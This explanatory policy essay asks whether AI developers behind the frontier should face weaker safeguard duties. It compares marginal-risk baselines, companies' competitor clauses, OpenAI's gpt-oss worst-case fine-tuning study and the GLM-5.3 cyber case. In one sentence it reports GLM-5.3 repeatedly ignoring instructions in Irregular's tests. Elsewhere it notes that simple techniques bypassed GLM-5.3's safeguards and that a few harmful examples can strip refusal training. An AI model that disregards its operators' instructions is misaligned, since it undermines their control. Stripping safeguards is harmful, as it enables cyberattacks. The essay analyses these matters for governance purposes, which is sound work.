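# Should AI developers behind the frontier be allowed weaker safeguards?

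## What does it mean to tie a developer's safeguards to what rivals already offer?

Developers of advanced AI models use safeguards to lower the risk from those models, such as training them to refuse dangerous requests, filtering their answers, limiting who may use them, and protecting their files from theft. Safeguards cost money and can delay a release. Suppose a developer finishes a model that is about as good at breaking into computer networks as several models already on the market. Does it need the safeguards that the leading company adopted when its model first reached that level? Some people in AI governance think it doesn't, because they believe the new model adds little danger when the capability is already available. They are defending a capability-relative duty, one whose strictness depends on how a model's capabilities compare with those of other models.

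Z.ai, a Chinese developer, faced such a decision in August 2026. In April, its American rival Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyber exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders. Z.ai presented its own model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August but at first withheld the files needed to run it. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, it did so because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. Vetted security partners then evaluated the model for two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and from 28 August anyone could download it.

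Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in that finding. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was Irregular's strongest result yet from an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

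### Leaders, followers and their safeguards

The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time and the few developers that build them. A follower is a developer whose best model reaches a capability after the leading developer's model does. This delay is called the capability lag. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, put the lag at four to seven months for the cyber skills of the best downloadable model in mid-2026.

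A developer can be behind the frontier in one capability and not in another. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 (83.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). It was behind both at exploiting the flaws. A developer's position can also differ between a narrow skill and overall ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation of the previous model in the series, matched its cyber capabilities to those of a model from February 2026 and its overall capabilities to those of one from December 2025. A claim to be "behind the frontier" should therefore specify the capability.

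Models also differ in how people access them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights (the numerical parameters that make the model work) on computers it controls, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can watch for abuse, close accounts and fix a fault for everyone at once. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stresses that nobody can recall these weights once they are released. A hosting site may delete its copy, but people who saved the files still have them.

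Three kinds of safeguard matter in this dispute:

- Safeguards against misuse include refusal training, filters on requests and answers, monitoring of accounts, and limits on access. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.
- Safeguards against theft protect the weights from outside hackers and from insiders. A thief who copied the weights of a closed model could strip out its other protections. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that current security would stop the most sophisticated attackers.
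- Safeguards against misaligned behaviour deal with actions that neither the developer nor the user wanted. They include testing for such behaviour before release, monitoring what a model does when it works on its own, and restricting the tools it can reach. Irregular's tests gave an example of the problem, since GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions.

Publishing a model's weights removes many of its safeguards. Protecting the weights from theft no longer serves a purpose, and the published files do not include the developer's filters and account checks. The effects of training remain in the model, but refusal training is easy to remove. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. Removing hazardous material from the data before training is more durable because users cannot reactivate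 knowledge the model never acquired, though they can still supply the missing information from other sources.

Most large developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which their policies call for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. Whether a rival's model should affect what happens at a threshold depends on how one measures risk.

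### Risk compared with what?

Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, regardless of what else exists. Older industries often set limits in these terms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and the British rule that a risk of death above one in ten thousand per year of a nuclear plant's operation is unacceptable. Nobody can yet calculate such a number reliably for an AI model, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, and there is little data to estimate them from.

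Marginal risk is easier to work with. It is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline:

marginal risk = R(baseline + model) − R(baseline)

Here R is expected harm, the sum of each possible harm's severity multiplied by its likelihood. The formula can't be applied until someone defines the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a model with heightened marginal risk as "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". That description doesn't specify whether models released last month count as existing tools.

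*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four baselines for measuring a model's risk: human performance, the state of the world at some past date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The choice of baseline can determine which safeguards a model gets, as an invented example shows. A developer has built a model called Heron. In a trial with every model's safeguards switched off, people with basic technical training attempt a difficult and dangerous task, and 40 percent of those using Heron succeed. The developer's policy is to apply its strongest safeguards to any model that raises the success rate by ten percentage points or more.

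| Baseline | Success rate without Heron | Added by Heron | Strongest safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no AI model | 5% | 35 points | Yes |
| People with the AI models of 2023 | 8% | 32 points | Yes |
| People with the developer's previous model | 25% | 15 points | Yes |
| People with the best competing model | 40% | 0 points | No |

Heron is the same model in every row. Only the circumstances differ, and in the last row they include an equally capable rival. The row for the previous model is also less reliable than it looks. If the developer had released an intermediate version with a success rate of 33 percent, the same Heron model would add only seven percentage points and would not need the strongest safeguards by that measure.

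Comparing a model with the AI models of 2023 uses a fixed baseline, while comparing it with the riskiest models available today uses a moving one, which each new release can raise. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these "pre-AI" and "post-AI" baselines and finds that developers do not consistently specify which they use. Some thresholds do name a date or condition. For example, OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline.

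A success rate in a trial is only part of what determines risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds are a proxy for risk and tend to leave out other factors, such as who the likely attackers are. Zero in the last row of the table means that a person with Heron can do no more than a person with the rival model. The developer still can't tell from it how many people would use Heron who would never have used the rival model.

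### Three rules that are easy to confuse

Two people who say that developers behind the frontier should face lighter demands may have quite different rules in mind. Those who want the same demands for every developer sometimes overlook what their own threshold measures.

Under a uniform threshold, every developer whose model passes a given level of dangerous capability must apply the same safeguards, even if it gets there six months after the leader. Rivals' models don't affect this requirement as long as the threshold uses a fixed baseline. But if the threshold is defined as "substantially more dangerous than anything now available", the rule is uniform only in form, because the first model to meet that definition may be the only one that ever does.

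Another rule reserves the strictest duties for the leader. Tse and colleagues propose something close to this for open-weight models, in a framework produced jointly by Z.ai and the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. A release that exceeds the closed frontier would need the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One at parity would need standardised evaluation and shared guidance, and one well below would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry. The framework also sets red lines at which a developer should suspend release, regardless of where the frontier is. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models should meet stricter limits than closed ones because fewer controls still work once the weights are published.

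Tying safeguards to rivals can also mean letting a developer weaken the strong safeguards it would otherwise owe if a rival offers a similar capability with weaker ones. Several companies have put this kind of provision, called a competitor clause, in their safety policies. The permission isn't necessarily limited to followers, since a leader could also invoke it once a laxer company had caught up.

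The three rules would give Heron's developer different answers, and those answers would depend on different facts. In the table below, Heron has passed the capability threshold, measured against a fixed baseline, and a rival reached the same level first.

| Rule | What the developer must know | If the rival's model has strong safeguards | If the rival's model has none that work |
|---|---|---|---|
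| Uniform threshold | Heron's own capability | Full safeguards | Full safeguards |
| Strictest duties for the leader alone | Heron's capability and the frontier's | Lighter safeguards | Lighter safeguards |
| Permission to relax | Both models' capabilities and the rival's safeguards | Full safeguards | May weaken them |

The leader-only rule and the permission to relax lead to different results in the column where the rival has strong safeguards. Even if Heron adds no new capability, and so falls outside the leader-only rule, its developer can't use the permission to relax because no rival has weaker safeguards.

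Other industries do compare new systems with existing ones, but usually to hold the new ones to a standard. In European transport regulation, the GAMAB principle (from the French for "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so a new railway line can't qualify by matching the worst line in the country. Williams and colleagues similarly find it hard to imagine an aviation regulator letting an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

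### Two senses of "already available"

The argument for weaker safeguards usually rests on the claim that a capability is already available. "Available" can mean that people can use the capability with another developer's safeguards in place, or that they can use it without any safeguards.

When one model refuses to help a would-be misuser, they may switch to another available model, which is called substitution. A rival model is a poor substitute if they can't get access to it or if it would also refuse, however capable it is. Claude Mythos Preview was available to selected defenders from April 2026, so it was of little use to a criminal without an account. Nobody controls who uses a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3.

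In the Heron trial, the 40 percent success rate for the best competing model came from testers who had switched off its safeguards. Suppose that people using that model as sold, with refusals and filters in place, succeed only 9 percent of the time. If Heron's developer then releases it without effective safeguards, Heron raises a misuser's chance of success by 31 points, rather than zero. With safeguards as good as the rival's, Heron too might yield about 9 percent, and so add nothing. The baseline can be described as "a competitor's model" whether that model's safeguards are on or off.

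Tse and colleagues say that an open model adds minimal risk if it replicates capabilities that are "already cheap and accessible elsewhere", but their proposed tiers compare a release with the closed frontier by capability alone, not by access. An open-weight model that equalled the best closed models would land in the middle tier even if it were the first to offer their abilities without a working safeguard.

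In practice, the difference between access to a closed model and access to open weights is a matter of degree. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still bypass closed models' safeguards at a high rate, though the rate has been falling. Customers allowed to retrain a closed model through its developer's service can also sometimes override its refusals. Open weights that are free to download still cost money to run. GLM-5.3 needs hardware that can hold at least 217 gigabytes, and adapting the largest models takes skill as well as money. But after a model is released, one well-equipped team can remove its safeguards and publish the altered version for people who couldn't have removed them themselves.

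Within two weeks, Z.ai moved GLM-5.3 from controlled testing by vetted partners to open download. American companies already offered strong cyber capabilities to customers who accepted their restrictions, but Irregular had tested no other unrestricted model as capable as GLM-5.3.

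## Why might a developer that adds no new capability need weaker safeguards?

Suppose another developer finishes a model with the same hacking skills as GLM-5.3. If the new model refuses to help someone break into a company's network, that person can download GLM-5.3 instead. The refusal protects nobody, but the developer still paid for the training and filters behind it, and those filters probably also turned away some security staff testing their own systems. Defenders of a capability-relative duty conclude that this developer should be allowed weaker safeguards than the first developer to reach the capability.

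### The premises

The argument assumes that people who want to misuse a new model could use an existing one instead. This is most plausible when the existing model has open weights. Criminals also have less reason to steal a model if they can download an equally capable one. Williams and colleagues quote a Google DeepMind policy that allows for lower security on roughly these grounds. Substitution matters much less for accidents, because they can happen to users who weren't looking for a dangerous model.

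A second claim is that safeguards burden both developers and legitimate users. Williams and colleagues accept that safeguards can require money and time and may put a company at a disadvantage against laxer rivals. They give no figures, and they add that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff. The burden on legitimate users is easier to see. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that looking for flaws in software isn't necessarily misuse, so a developer has to distinguish an attacker's request from a defender's when the two may look alike. They also mention researchers who needed a model without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech.

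Required safeguards are an even greater burden for a developer that wants to publish its weights. A follower that keeps its weights private can add account checks and filters and still sell its model, but a rule that requires those controls effectively bans an open-weight release.

The last premise is the principle that a duty should be proportionate to the harm it prevents. Two developers with identical models could then owe different safeguards, because one can prevent much more harm than the other. Someone who thinks a developer is responsible for what people do with its model, even when they could have done the same with another, will reject the argument even if both factual claims are true.

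### How much harm do a follower's safeguards prevent?

A small model with invented numbers shows how much depends on substitution. Suppose N = 1,000 people want to use AI for some serious crime. A share u of them would use a weakly safeguarded model that already exists, and each person who uses a model of this strength succeeds with probability p = 1%. The follower's model is equally capable. If the follower keeps its safeguards, they stop everyone who tries it. If it drops them, the people who wouldn't have used the older model use the new one. The expected number of successful crimes is:

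- with the follower's safeguards: N × u × p
- without them: N × p

The follower's safeguards therefore prevent N × (1 − u) × p crimes. If N is 1,000, u is 90% and p is 1%, 900 people use the existing model and 9 of them are expected to succeed. Dropping the follower's safeguards gives the other 100 people a usable model, which raises the expected number of crimes from 9 to 10.

| Share who would use the existing model (u) | Successes if the follower keeps its safeguards | Successes if it drops them | Prevented by the safeguards |
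|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The first developer to reach the capability is in the top row, because misusers have no other model to switch to. Its safeguards prevent ten crimes, while the same safeguards on the follower's model prevent one, or none if every misuser would switch.

To apply the principle of proportionality, let H be the harm from one successful crime and C the cost of the safeguards, measured in the same units. The safeguards are worth their cost if

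N × (1 − u) × p × H > C

Suppose the safeguards impose a burden equal to the harm from three crimes. The leader should adopt them because they prevent ten crimes, but the follower at u = 90% should not, because there they prevent only one. At u = 70%, the follower's safeguards would prevent three crimes, so their benefit would equal their burden.

The severity of the crime matters as much as the share who would switch. One more case of fraud may be acceptable in exchange for a cheaper and less restrictive model, but one more engineered epidemic would not be, so even a follower at u = 99% might need full safeguards against harm on that scale. The argument is therefore weakest for the catastrophic risks that most capability thresholds address, unless substitution is nearly complete.

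A real developer would also have to estimate u, which benchmark scores don't measure. The model keeps N and p fixed, although one more weakly safeguarded AI system might attract new misusers or improve their chances.

### From open models to rival models

This way of thinking grew out of a debate over whether developers should publish weights at all. In an early policy brief, Bommasani, Kapoor and others asked readers to consider the marginal risk of open models, which meant comparing them with closed models or pre-existing technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). Kapoor and colleagues then developed the idea into a method. They thought people were talking past each other. One researcher would show that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and another would answer that the same information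 was on the internet.

Their framework has six steps for each kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

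Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said those six were insufficient to show an increase in marginal risk, but that this didn't make them wrong.

They also worked through two cases themselves and reached opposite results, although older tools existed in both. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had tools for the job and defenders could use AI too, with better access to their own systems. For sexual images made without the subject's consent, they judged the marginal risk considerable. People had long used Photoshop for this, and one Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 such images, but open models could produce images of specific people and made the work much easier for non-experts.

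The finding on software flaws is now out of date. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, but they wrote more than two years before Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it could build working exploits.

They allowed the baseline to be pre-existing technologies, closed models, or "other relevant reference points". When they discussed closed models, they asked what publishing weights adds compared with selling controlled access, and they warned against assuming that closed models' safeguards work. They did not argue that a developer can use weaker safeguards because a competitor reached the same capability first, though their wording allows that comparison. They also said that the framework alone can't determine whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh marginal benefits against marginal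 risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

California's advisers recommended a narrower comparison. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for their advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, which they defined as risk beyond what society already accepts from "prior technologies" such as search engines. This baseline is fixed and doesn't include rival AI models.

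Under the California baseline, a follower doesn't get weaker duties for being second. Bommasani and colleagues also recorded how quickly the gap with older tools was widening. They cited a result in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and noted that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. To argue for weaker duties for followers, someone would have to go beyond this advice and count other developers' current models as part of the baseline.

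### How OpenAI assessed gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, after considering what other open models could already do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the decision. The first was whether attackers could train the larger model further until it reached "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's policy calls for stronger safeguards. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI answered no to both. Only the second question depended on rivals' models, so the justification was only partly capability-relative.

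The evidence came from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2025 paper by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI. They argued that testing a model as released misses what a determined attacker could turn it into, so they tried to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and tested the altered versions. They assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing who could not build such a model from scratch.

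They compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In cybersecurity, they compared it only with o3.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: obscure practical knowledge | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
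| Biology: errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Biology: long answers about creating threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Biology: problems in unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Better than all three |
| Cybersecurity: professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Cybersecurity: attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

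In four more biology tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. The model mostly failed at general skills, such as managing time and using tools, rather than at hacking itself. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. Needing that many attempts would deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

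The team did not give the other open-weight models the same training as gpt-oss, so it underestimated the worst that attackers could do with them. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little. But the team's training data were small and incomplete, and an attacker with better data or software might have made gpt-oss more dangerous, which weakens that conclusion.

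Wallace and colleagues also assumed that models differ only in their test scores, though they acknowledged that ease of use might matter too. This omission matters because gpt-oss-120b runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller model needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. A model that only matches its rivals' scores could still reach people who lack the hardware to run those rivals.

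A delay of a few weeks can leave a new model adding almost nothing, because other developers may release better models in the meantime. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and the SecureBio tests it finished during that period showed a modest lead for gpt-oss. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. It wrote that these two models had improved so much that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art.

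Outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) examined OpenAI's method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked most urgent.

The gpt-oss case is a fairly cautious use of the argument, because OpenAI also checked the model against a threshold that didn't depend on rivals' releases. Wallace and colleagues recommended that other open-weight developers consider absolute risk as well, warning that a series of releases could otherwise gradually make open models dangerous even if no single release made a large difference. Their cybersecurity results were also soon out of date, as GLM-5.3 completed some of the multi-stage attack scenarios in Irregular's tests a year later.

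### What would lighter duties make possible?

If a follower's safeguards prevent little harm, even a modest benefit could justify relaxing them. Most of the claimed benefits come from open weights, which developers could publish more easily under lighter duties.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that many studies of how models work, and of their safety, need access to the weights. They add that closed developers regularly retire old models, so earlier experiments cannot be repeated. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai co-wrote, also argue that open weights help research, and that they suit places with poor internet connections, work with data that must stay on site, and languages that large companies neglect. OpenAI claimed that open models benefit global health, where cost and privacy can rule out a closed service. It reported that gpt-oss-120b came close to o3 on HealthBench, a test based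 on realistic health conversations.

Defensive use is the benefit that most directly counters the risk. Tse and colleagues say defenders can adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own systems to find flaws and respond to attacks, without depending on a few closed providers. Kapoor and colleagues cite work in which language models extended the reach of OSS-Fuzz, a widely used tool for finding software flaws. Z.ai and OpenAI had models to promote when they made their claims, but the academic researchers reached similar conclusions about research access.

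A developer behind the frontier that weakened its filters but kept its model closed would provide only some of these benefits. Its users would get fewer refusals, but they still couldn't inspect the model or keep their data on their own machines.

Legitimate users can also switch to the existing model, which weakens the argument more than its defenders usually acknowledge. In the example of the 1,000 would-be misusers, if full safeguards also turn away 2,000 people with legitimate requests, a leader turns away 200 legitimate users for each of the ten crimes it prevents. A follower turns away the same 2,000 people and prevents one crime, but if 90 percent of those people can switch to the existing model, only 200 lose anything. The follower's safeguards then harm 200 legitimate users per crime prevented, the same ratio as the leader's.

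The case for lighter duties therefore depends on either burdens that don't shrink when users switch, such as the developer's own spending and delay, or legitimate users switching less readily than criminals. The second is plausible because a hospital or bank may have rules about which suppliers it can use, whereas a criminal can ignore a model's licence.

A follower can also offer advantages other than new capabilities, such as speed, price or another source of supply. Amazon (2026) introduced its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December as one that customers could run on their own hardware and customise with their own data. On the company's internal coding tests, Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model already available.

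## What do developers' own safety policies say about rivals?

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with rival models to justify a single release. Several companies have also written such comparisons into their standing safety policies, as competitor clauses. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with a published safety framework and found that at least six considered competitors' models when assessing risk. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The first three are frontier developers, so these clauses aren't only for followers. xAI, Nvidia and Shanghai AI Lab also had frameworks, but Williams and colleagues didn't list them as making this comparison.

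| Company | Date of policy | What a rival's model can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Whether Anthropic must delay a very capable model or match others' safeguards |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | How strong the safeguards must be after a model passes a threshold |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | How well the company must protect a model's weights from theft |
| Meta | February 2025 | Whether a model reaches the most serious threshold |
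| Microsoft | February 2025 | Whether a model has a dangerous capability, and at what level |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Possibly, whether a model reaches a threshold |

For every company except Anthropic, the table gives the policy in force in October 2025. Companies revise these policies often, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2026

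The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. Its example was a reckless developer who was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, in a case where AI could help stop them. The purpose of the exception was to stop the other developer, not to save the cost of safeguards.

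Anthropic widened the clause in October 2024. It might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add only a little risk. If it did lower its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

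Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still included the clause in a footnote. At the front of the document, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the footnote an "escape clause" and conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle, although many readers had taken them as binding.

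Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced the footnote with an appendix on competitors. The company argued that the total risk depends on many developers. If one paused to build safeguards while others went ahead without any, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

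Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Whatever its rivals do, it promises to keep at least its current protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. These protections include filters, access controls, continual testing for ways around the filters, and security measures. More demanding measures have become recommendations for the industry. One is RAND Security Level 4, a standard for protecting model weights from theft by state-level attackers.

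Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its starting point. It used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if its competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The reversal matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what a rival is doing. Under the old policy, Anthropic had no grounds for lowering its own requirements if it couldn't tell how well a rival protected its model. Under the new one, the stricter commitments don't take effect unless Anthropic knows enough about rivals to determine that they apply, and it accepts that it often won't.

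### When does Anthropic promise to wait?

The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Its Appendix A covers three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and no competitor will have one soon | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
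| Competitors have strong safety measures | All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Both promises of delay depend on the term "highly capable", which covers only models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help design a new biological weapon wouldn't count unless it also crossed that threshold. Hacking skills don't count either, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations in the February rewrite. The cyber skills of a rival model like GLM-5.3 would therefore not be enough to make either promise apply.

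Anthropic would cross the research threshold if its models became able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress would also cross it, as long as the automation of research could plausibly account for much of the change and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their methods 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the speed, developers would make two such years of progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

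A follower can end the leader's duty to wait by catching up. Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model and needs nine months to make a strong argument that it's safe. If a competitor catches up after four months, Anthropic no longer has a significant lead, so its promise to delay while it has one lapses. It would still have to wait if all the competitors that had caught up had strong safety measures, because it would then have to match them. But if one of them didn't, neither of the promises of delay in Appendix A would apply, even though a careless rival with an equally capable model is the situation that worries Anthropic most.

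Anthropic has a separate procedure for that situation. It applies when Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add relatively little to the risk from others. The company must then publish the following in its Risk Report, a document it issues every three to six months:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
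- how that comparison affected its assessment of risk
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve these reports. If the argument from marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep Anthropic to its public mission.

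The policy therefore uses both kinds of baseline. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace scarce experts in a world that otherwise had only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's new release can't change that threshold. Anthropic considers rivals later, when it decides whether to go ahead with a model that poses a high risk. It has also promised to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is small.

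Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the research threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on current models. A day earlier, it had concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Appendix A applies to a model that Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop, but Anthropic didn't identify the future models in the filing or say when they would arrive. It said it was still evaluating the implications.

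Anthropic can also delay a model when Appendix A doesn't require it. It made this freedom explicit in April, according to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay for its latest model (Johnson, 2026). He said the filters against misuse weren't yet good enough for a more capable model. That judgement concerns Anthropic's own safeguards and doesn't depend on what rivals have. Johnson adds that Amodei suggested Anthropic wouldn't stand by while competitors passed it, and that the pause was meant to encourage other companies to support a wider halt.

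### GovAI's assessment of the change

Williams and Freund work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, and helped to write its October 2025 brief on competitor clauses. They were at first "rather negative" about Anthropic's February rewrite. They thought Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks, because it no longer implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep risk acceptable. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

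Williams and Freund became more positive after considering what Anthropic would have done under the old policy. It could have paused and fallen behind, or used the escape clause and carried on. Relying on the clause would have given the company a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They thought it better for Anthropic to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, especially as it kept its existing safeguards.

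The new policy doesn't remove that incentive. Anthropic may still rely on marginal risk when the risk across the industry is high, and its own staff write the analysis. The board and the trust provide a check, but the policy guarantees an outside review only if the trust asks for one or if a report on a highly capable model has redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions. Williams and Freund similarly complain that the new arrangements still rely largely on self-reporting.

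They also argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and that it could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. Anthropic has since done some of both. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development. It also noted that Anthropic had committed on its own to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. A company in a race can evidently make unilateral promises, at least when they don't force it to stop.

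### OpenAI's conditions for weaker safeguards

OpenAI had no competitor clause in its first safety policy, the Preparedness Framework of 2023. It added one in April 2025. The clause applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability and does not use safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must be able to "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its own safeguards for the same type of capability, on these conditions:

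- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.
- OpenAI must share information to support its claim that they are.

These terms are stricter than Anthropic's former clause, which could apply before a rival had reached the threshold. OpenAI must wait until the rival has the capability. A rival's capability in one area also doesn't justify weaker safeguards in another, so a rival's biology model would give OpenAI no reason to relax its safeguards against hacking.

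Confirming the facts can still be difficult. Williams and colleagues note that companies struggle to measure even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete or exaggerated, and it can't see some safeguards from outside. Williams and colleagues add that companies' frameworks don't explain how the companies would make these comparisons.

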